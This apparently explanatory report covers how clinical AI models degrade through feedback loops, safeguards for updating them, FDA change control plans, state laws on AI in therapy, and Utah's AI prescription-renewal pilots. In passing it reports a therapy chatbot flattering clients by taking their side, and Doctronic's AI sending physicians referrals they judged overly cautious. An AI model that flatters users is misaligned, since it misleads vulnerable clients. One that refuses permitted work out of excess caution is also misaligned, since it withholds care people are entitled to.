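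In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated how large the effect could be. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate clinicians acting on predictions, and varied how often clinicians acted and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. If its specificity had been 80%, a 39% loss would reduce it to about 49%, raising false alarms from 20 to 51 in every 100 patients who survive.

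A hospital can have this problem without retraining any model. In another simulation, a kidney injury model was already in use when the researchers built a model to predict death, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid called this a "model-eat-model world" in remarks published by Medical Xpress (2023) and wanted a system to track the people whom predictions affect.

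These ranges depend on what the researchers assumed about clinicians' behaviour and the treatment's effectiveness, and hospitals rarely know either beforehand. The simulations covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care records, so the percentages don't apply to a chatbot.

### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cancer centre that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients it predicts will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited most.

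Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the centre treated everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second were alive after six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group are still alive at six months, but only 20 of the second. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, is here the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

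Retraining a model on outcomes it influenced can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get the machine and die, so the model estimates a 0% chance after it is retrained on their outcomes.

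Something similar could happen in therapy. One supporter whom Thieme and colleagues consulted imagined being discouraged by a prediction that a patient wouldn't improve. If supporters then put in less effort, fewer of those patients would recover and the predictions would look more accurate.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a clinic starts using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If the crisis rate among the 1,000 high-risk patients above stayed at 20%, it would mean the phone calls had no effect.

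The proofs cover a simplified clinic that used to treat everyone or no one and now follows the model's threshold exactly. Real clinicians overrule models, which makes the effects less predictable. But a single example is enough to show that a developer can't judge from a model's accuracy alone whether it helps patients.

### Ways to keep the data usable

Both groups of researchers recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or clinical teams get the model and others don't. These trials show directly whether patients do better with the model, and the teams without it produce records that its predictions haven't influenced. But the trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date before the results arrive.

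Another option is to predict the outcome under each treatment. The model might estimate a patient's risk as 20% without a phone call and 10% with one, so a successful call would no longer make her look safe. This approach requires good records of who received a call and why. If clinicians call the patients who sound worst, and the records don't show how they sounded, the calls may appear useless.

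*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a group of patients who don't receive interventions guided by a predictive score, so that their outcomes can safely be used to update it. The researchers developed methods for choosing the size of this group and demonstrated them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

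To estimate a 20% crisis rate to within four percentage points with this method, the clinic would have to leave out nearly 400 high-risk patients. If acting on the score halves the rate, about 40 of them would have a crisis that the clinic could have prevented, which is hard to justify when the score predicts suicide risk. A clinic could instead use records from a silent deployment, before anyone acted on the scores, although those records gradually go out of date.

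*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier AI-guided decisions influenced, and acknowledges that this leaves less data to learn from. The loss would be greatest for high-risk patients, whose data matter most. In the worked example, clinicians acted on all 1,000 flagged patients, so discounting those records would leave the model with almost no recent data on people at high risk.

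### Three less obvious faults in clinicians' feedback

Even accurate corrections can make a model worse if reviewers read only flagged conversations, because the developer learns which flags were false alarms but not which dangers the software missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, reviewers would label 45 true cases and 498 false alarms but would not see the five missed cases. Retraining on those labels would probably reduce false alarms, but it could easily increase misses. The main protection is to label a random sample of unflagged conversations as well. Grow Therapy's reviewers already read such a sample.

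Clinicians' edits also tend to stay close to the draft they started from. A clinician who would have written four sentences may accept ten after fixing the worst one, and a chatbot trained on the result learns to write ten. Councyl, NiceDay and Deeploy tried to measure a similar pull on therapists' decisions with this formula:

final probability = λ × model's probability + (1 − λ) × therapist's initial probability

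Here λ is the weight that the therapist gives to the model, and it can increase with the model's confidence. The best estimate of λ was about 0.30 when the model was certain. At that weight, a therapist who was 45% likely to contact a client would become 62% likely to do so after the model recommended contact with 100% confidence. The estimate wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the recommendations may not have influenced the therapists. If they did, the companies retrained their models partly on the models' own advice. The companies already had the therapists' unaided decisions about the same 270 cases, which would have been safer to use.

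Clinicians also don't respond to many outputs, and developers shouldn't treat this as approval, just as they shouldn't with tired caregivers. A NiceDay therapist might not contact the twentieth client on the list because her half hour is over. Deeploy's monitoring software reports the share of rated suggestions that therapists rejected, but that number can mislead too. If therapists see 200 suggestions, rate 20 and reject ten, the software reports 50% disagreement. The true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 180 they would have rejected.

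### Safeguards for an update

The clinic should start by recording the model's version and output, whether the clinician opened that output, any decision she made before seeing it, her final decision and what care the patient then received. Vaid and colleagues likewise conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model if prediction is to remain viable.

The clinic then needs a sample of cases that nobody uses for training. For a risk model, this could be the held-out patients or the records from the silent deployment. For a chatbot, it could be conversations that clinicians labelled without seeing any flags or scores. The clinic has to replace these cases from time to time so that developers don't end up tuning the system to them.

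Every past failure should become a permanent test. Grow Therapy's psychologists base test cases on patterns in real conversations, and the test set includes harmless conversations that shouldn't lead to a crisis response. The invented clinic would keep the message about the drowsy girl and add variations, such as a boy who wants to double his dose after a bad day, because a new instruction might fix only the exact wording someone complained about.

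Grow Therapy runs A/B tests on versions that pass, giving some clients the new version and others the current one. It compares quality scores, safety measures and outcomes such as whether clients sound more positive by the end. A version that still has the fault the company was trying to remove could score well on that last measure, because a client who is told she is right about her sister may well finish the conversation happier.

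A/B tests are also inefficient for rare dangers. If one conversation in 200 involves serious risk, reliably detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would take about 80,000 conversations. It is better to run the current and new safety models on the same conversations, let only the current one act, and have clinicians read the cases where the models disagree.

Finally, the clinic must be able to restore an earlier version of the system. This requires saved copies of the weights, instructions, thresholds and memory settings, and someone with the authority to restore them at night. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the clinic can return to the old version only while the supplier still offers it. Outcomes from the weeks when the faulty version was live stay in the records even after the clinic restores the old one, so the clinic should mark them before anyone trains on them.

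### Locked models and change control plans

A developer can avoid much of this by locking the model until the next release. A locked model can't learn from bad feedback, but its predictions can get worse as the patients and the clinic change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested this on children's emergency visits. The AUC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, whereas weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly.

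The benefit was smaller in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which covered six years. The unchanged model averaged 0.875, compared with 0.893 when the researchers retrained it every six months and 0.892 every quarter. Both studies replayed past records, so presumably no earlier prediction had influenced who was admitted. Retraining would be riskier for a model that clinicians act on.

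In the United States, a manufacturer may need to apply to the FDA again before it changes an authorised medical device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can get some changes approved in advance by listing them in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. According to the guidance text republished by Innolitics, the plan describes the changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks.

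Suppose an authorised chatbot had the panic problem. Its plan might let the manufacturer raise the threshold within a stated range, provided the new version still catches at least 285 of 300 reserved conversations involving suicidal thoughts. The assessment would estimate how many people in danger might no longer see a crisis line, and explain how the manufacturer would notice such cases.

The law firm King & Spalding quotes the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, which says that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications". A promise to keep learning from clinicians would therefore be too vague, and the plans suit changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A plan might not cover a fault like the coach's habit of taking sides, which reviewers discovered during use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some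 changes still require a new submission.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the monitoring in the FDA's earlier 2023 principles for these plans seems to focus on how well a model predicts. The retrained model in the worked example would pass such a test, because its estimate of 10% exactly matches the latest records, while the old model's 20% looks like a large error. A plan for a model that guides treatment should therefore also require the manufacturer to check what happens to patients after each update.

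Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan because so many parts can change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no rules and is open for comment until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that a device may change through its underlying model, prompts, safety filters or interface. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product. If the supplier updates that model, an old fault could return even if the clinic has changed no settings, so the clinic should also repeat its tests of old failures after each update.

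## Meeting legal duties and reducing review by stages

A clinic that pays clinicians to check its AI's output will eventually want to know whether they can check less of it, which depends partly on the law. Most laws on AI in health care specify who must be involved but set no standard for how well that person must catch errors.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for work such as session notes, and may let it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. The invented clinic's chatbot would probably be illegal in Illinois, however closely the therapist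 supervised it. The ban on detecting mental states, read literally, might also cover the software that flags suicidal messages.

| Law | Main duties | What the law requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | A licensed professional provides the therapy and approves any AI-drafted treatment plan | Presence of a licensed person |
| Nevada, AB 406 (2025) | Mental health professionals use AI only for administrative tasks and check its output; companies may not offer AI as mental health care | Presence of a licensed person who checks for accuracy |
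| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | Companies tell users that a mental health chatbot is AI, and may not sell users' health information | Nobody has to supervise conversations |
| California, AB 3030 (2024) | AI-written clinical messages carry a notice and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them | Presence, in exchange for dropping the notice |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (2024) | High-risk systems allow effective human oversight, and organisations assign suitable people to it | Competence, training and authority |

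None of these laws requires proof that human review prevents harm. Utah's comes closest. It gives companies a defence against some legal claims if, among other conditions, they involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and test that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. But the testing concerns the chatbot, so a company could pass without having any reviewers.

California's exemption applies no matter how carefully the provider reads the draft. Even if a clinician only skims it for ten seconds, the patient no longer gets the notice.

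Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. A clinic could use seeded errors to show that its reviewers can do this, although the article doesn't require such a test. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses, such as emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Many wellness chatbots will fall outside both groups.

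More American laws on AI are likely. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Woebot Health founder Alison Darcy cites estimates of more than 2,000 state bills on AI, though few may concern mental health.

### The FDA and the American Psychological Association

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee about the risks of a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression and how such a device should respond to suicidal users. The committee only gives advice, and the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 sets no rules, so manufacturers still have no federal standard for how much human review a therapy chatbot needs.

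In its 2025 ethical guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association (APA) tells psychologists to evaluate AI output critically and says they remain responsible for the final decision. In a November 2025 health advisory, the APA warns the public against using chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. Neither document gives a clinic a way to measure whether its reviewers are catching errors.

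### Who may be liable for an approved mistake

Suppose the therapist sends the draft telling the girl to skip her tablet, and the girl becomes seriously ill. In the United States, the girl's family could sue the therapist for malpractice. The court would consider whether a reasonably careful clinician would have sent the message, and the fact that software wrote it is unlikely to excuse the therapist.

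The clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It could also be at fault itself, for example if it expected a reviewer to approve a draft every 20 seconds, or if it knew from a seeded-error test that its reviewers missed 40% of harmful mistakes and did nothing. The family might sue the developer over a defective product, but the developer can argue that a trained professional made the final decision. Contracts between the developer and the clinic may determine who pays. A reviewer can therefore take on much of the developer's legal risk even if she had little chance of catching the error, which is the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier. New rules that take effect in December 2026 treat software as a product, which should make it easier to sue developers in the EU.

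Utah has agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription renewed by the company Doctronic's AI, but patients keep all their legal remedies. The parties signed the agreement, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

Doctronic's terms of service nevertheless claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Doctronic has bought insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

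### How Utah's prescription pilots work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Doctronic pilot covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of 192 listed drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

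The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with prescription records held by the Surescripts network. The AI then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it refers her to a physician. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician's review.

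A second company, Legion Health, signed an agreement in mid-March 2026 for its AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The agreement covers maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants and excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The AI must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical pass marks for Legion, which Doctronic's contract lacks.

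| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| One: physician checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients; no pass mark | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement |
| Two: physician checks every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients; no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement |
| Three: physician checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

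Press accounts of the Doctronic phases differ from the contract. Becker's Hospital Review and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) report that physicians will check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract lists nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 prescriptions rather than the contract's 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in phase two. The contract is the better guide, although state officials can amend the plan in writing.

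### What Doctronic's first months showed

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewing each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and a second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the rate. To correct this, a second physician would also have to check a sample of the renewals that the first approved. Even 97% is below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous.

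The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. As with HealthBench, this level of agreement is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show how many harmful renewals both the AI and the physician would miss.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so might save physicians' time, but the earlier reviews would then apply to a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

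About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians had authorised every prescription, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of what would happen without their authorisation.

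The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Its contract runs for 12 months from 24 October 2025, so unless the state extends it, it will expire before most of the planned stages begin. No results from Legion's pilot appear to be public.

### What critics say about the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. They also complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live.

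State officials refused the next day. They pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician approved every renewal in phase one. This answers the immediate safety concern well, but the board's objection will apply again in phase three, when nobody will check most renewals. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

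In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raises a concern about prescription renewals. A patient may mention a headache or rash, and someone has to judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI asks about side effects, so safety depends on how well it interprets the answers.

It also depends on information the patient may leave out. Surescripts lists prescriptions but may not show a recent blood test, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis. If another doctor has diagnosed bipolar disorder in a woman taking an antidepressant, the AI may not have that information unless she mentions it. The Office acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers.

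The Office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records or a free telehealth visit. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend both and record why patients decline. One of its reasons was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memo proposes mandatory blood tests for patients taking any of three drugs on the list, the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the exclusion protects patients less than the Office suggests. The list also includes ketorolac, a painkiller that patients should normally take for no more than five days. The Office did propose removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and later told the medical board that one drug had come off the list.

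The Office's better argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very thorough either. Clinicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills based on the pharmacy's records. The Office concedes this comparison is incomplete, partly because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable to the pilot and calls its safeguards meaningful.

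The federal position is also unsettled. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, but a state can't waive federal law. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but the pilots could be in legal trouble if it changed its mind.

### What a sound rule for reducing review needs

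Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that clinical AI should gain more autonomy as evidence accumulates. They describe three levels. At the first, a system raises alerts; at the second, it makes recommendations that people review; and at the third, it takes limited action under continued supervision. Deciding how much evidence should move a system up a level is harder than defining the levels.

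A rule for reducing review should start with the highest rate of harm that the clinic or regulator will accept. Legion's pass marks are a poor substitute because they are based on agreement. Its AI could pass phase one with four disagreements in 250 cases, even if all four were renewals for patients with signs of mania, but it would fail if it made five needless referrals. The threshold should be based on harmful decisions, ideally compared with the harm from physicians' ordinary renewals.

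The number of reviews then has to be large enough to test the threshold. By the calculation used for AMIE's chats, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 0.24% after 1,250 reviews that found none. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviews if none found a harmful renewal, or about 4,700 if one did.

Those cases also need to include enough of the riskier drugs. Doctronic's first 250 patients average about 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs, and only five of those drugs are blood thinners. Safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the AI can spot internal bleeding in someone taking apixaban. The state could count each risky class separately, or keep physicians checking those drugs after it stops full review of the rest.

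Having two stages helps. An AI that physicians agree with only 97% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. But during the second stage, patients would get their drugs before a physician had checked the renewal.

Independent physicians should do the grading, because a company's own staff may want its AI to advance to the next stage. The physicians could judge a mix of AI and physician renewals without knowing which are which. Some cases should contain planted errors. Utah has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic, which should make the results more convincing.

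The rule should also specify when to return to full review. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time, but the phase plan doesn't list any result that would return the pilot to full review. Officials could agree in advance to restore it after one death or two serious injuries linked to the AI's decisions. Paulus, Torous and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* that health systems give someone the authority to pause or modify AI when safety gets worse.

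Monthly samples would often detect a problem too late. If 10 of 10,000 renewals in a month were harmful, a random 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them, so the state would also need reports from pharmacists and hospitals. The company would have to keep enough physicians available to resume full review. After a major update, the AI should return to an earlier stage until it passes again.

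### Whether a human must always be involved

Experts disagree about whether a human must always be involved. In the American Academy's collection, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman argues that one must, partly because AI hasn't been shown to evaluate itself without bias. That is a strong reason for people outside the developer to measure the AI's results, but a weaker one for having a clinician check every output. Hank Greely, a law professor, would require a human until developers prove that their AI does at least as well alone.

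Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, wants oversight to depend on evidence of safety and believes that no generative AI is ready to treat diagnosed mental illness on its own. Staff had to step in 28 times during his own trial, which supports this caution. The psychologist Robert Levenson says researchers should compare disasters involving chatbots with those involving human therapists. Otherwise, the public may compare chatbots' worst cases with therapists' average ones.

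Kabrel and colleagues argue in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* that open-ended chatbots should for now be used within care that a clinician manages. The failures found in tests and audits support this view. But no trial has shown how much harm clinician-managed care prevents, and the responsible clinician can't help much if she never sees the warning or can't reach the patient. Kabrel and colleagues also warn that the work may move from therapists to already overstretched care coordinators.

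They accept that patients can use some prescribed programmes with fixed content, such as Rejoyn for depression and reSET-O for opioid addiction, largely without monitoring. This is reasonable because experts can check all the content in advance, and the programme can't generate dangerous new advice. Adding a generative chatbot removes this main reason for leaving the programme unmonitored. Even a fixed programme can fail to detect that a patient has become suicidal partway through, so the prescriber should choose patients carefully and arrange a follow-up. Authorisation also doesn't prove that a product works clinically, as Albitar and colleagues warned.

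The strongest objection to compulsory review is that people who have no clinician may get no help at all if they cannot use a chatbot unsupervised. The Utah Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other mental health care.

However, the reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own clinician. Doctronic's physicians have reviewed every renewal so far, and the company charges patients $4. That price may not last, since two minutes of a physician's time would cost $5 at $150 an hour. Compulsory review therefore makes a service slower and more expensive but doesn't necessarily prevent it, whereas a ban like the one in Illinois does.

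Removing the reviewer also wouldn't help everyone who lacks care. The Utah pilots only renew existing prescriptions, and a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) says that patients without internet access may not be able to use them. The benefit of chatbots that give medical advice is uncertain, because people in Bean and colleagues' experiment did no better with one than with their usual sources. The access argument is much stronger for a man who has taken the same allergy tablets for years and can't get an appointment. He risks little if the AI renews them without a physician, and a rule that exempted his tablets could still require a physician to check apixaban renewals.
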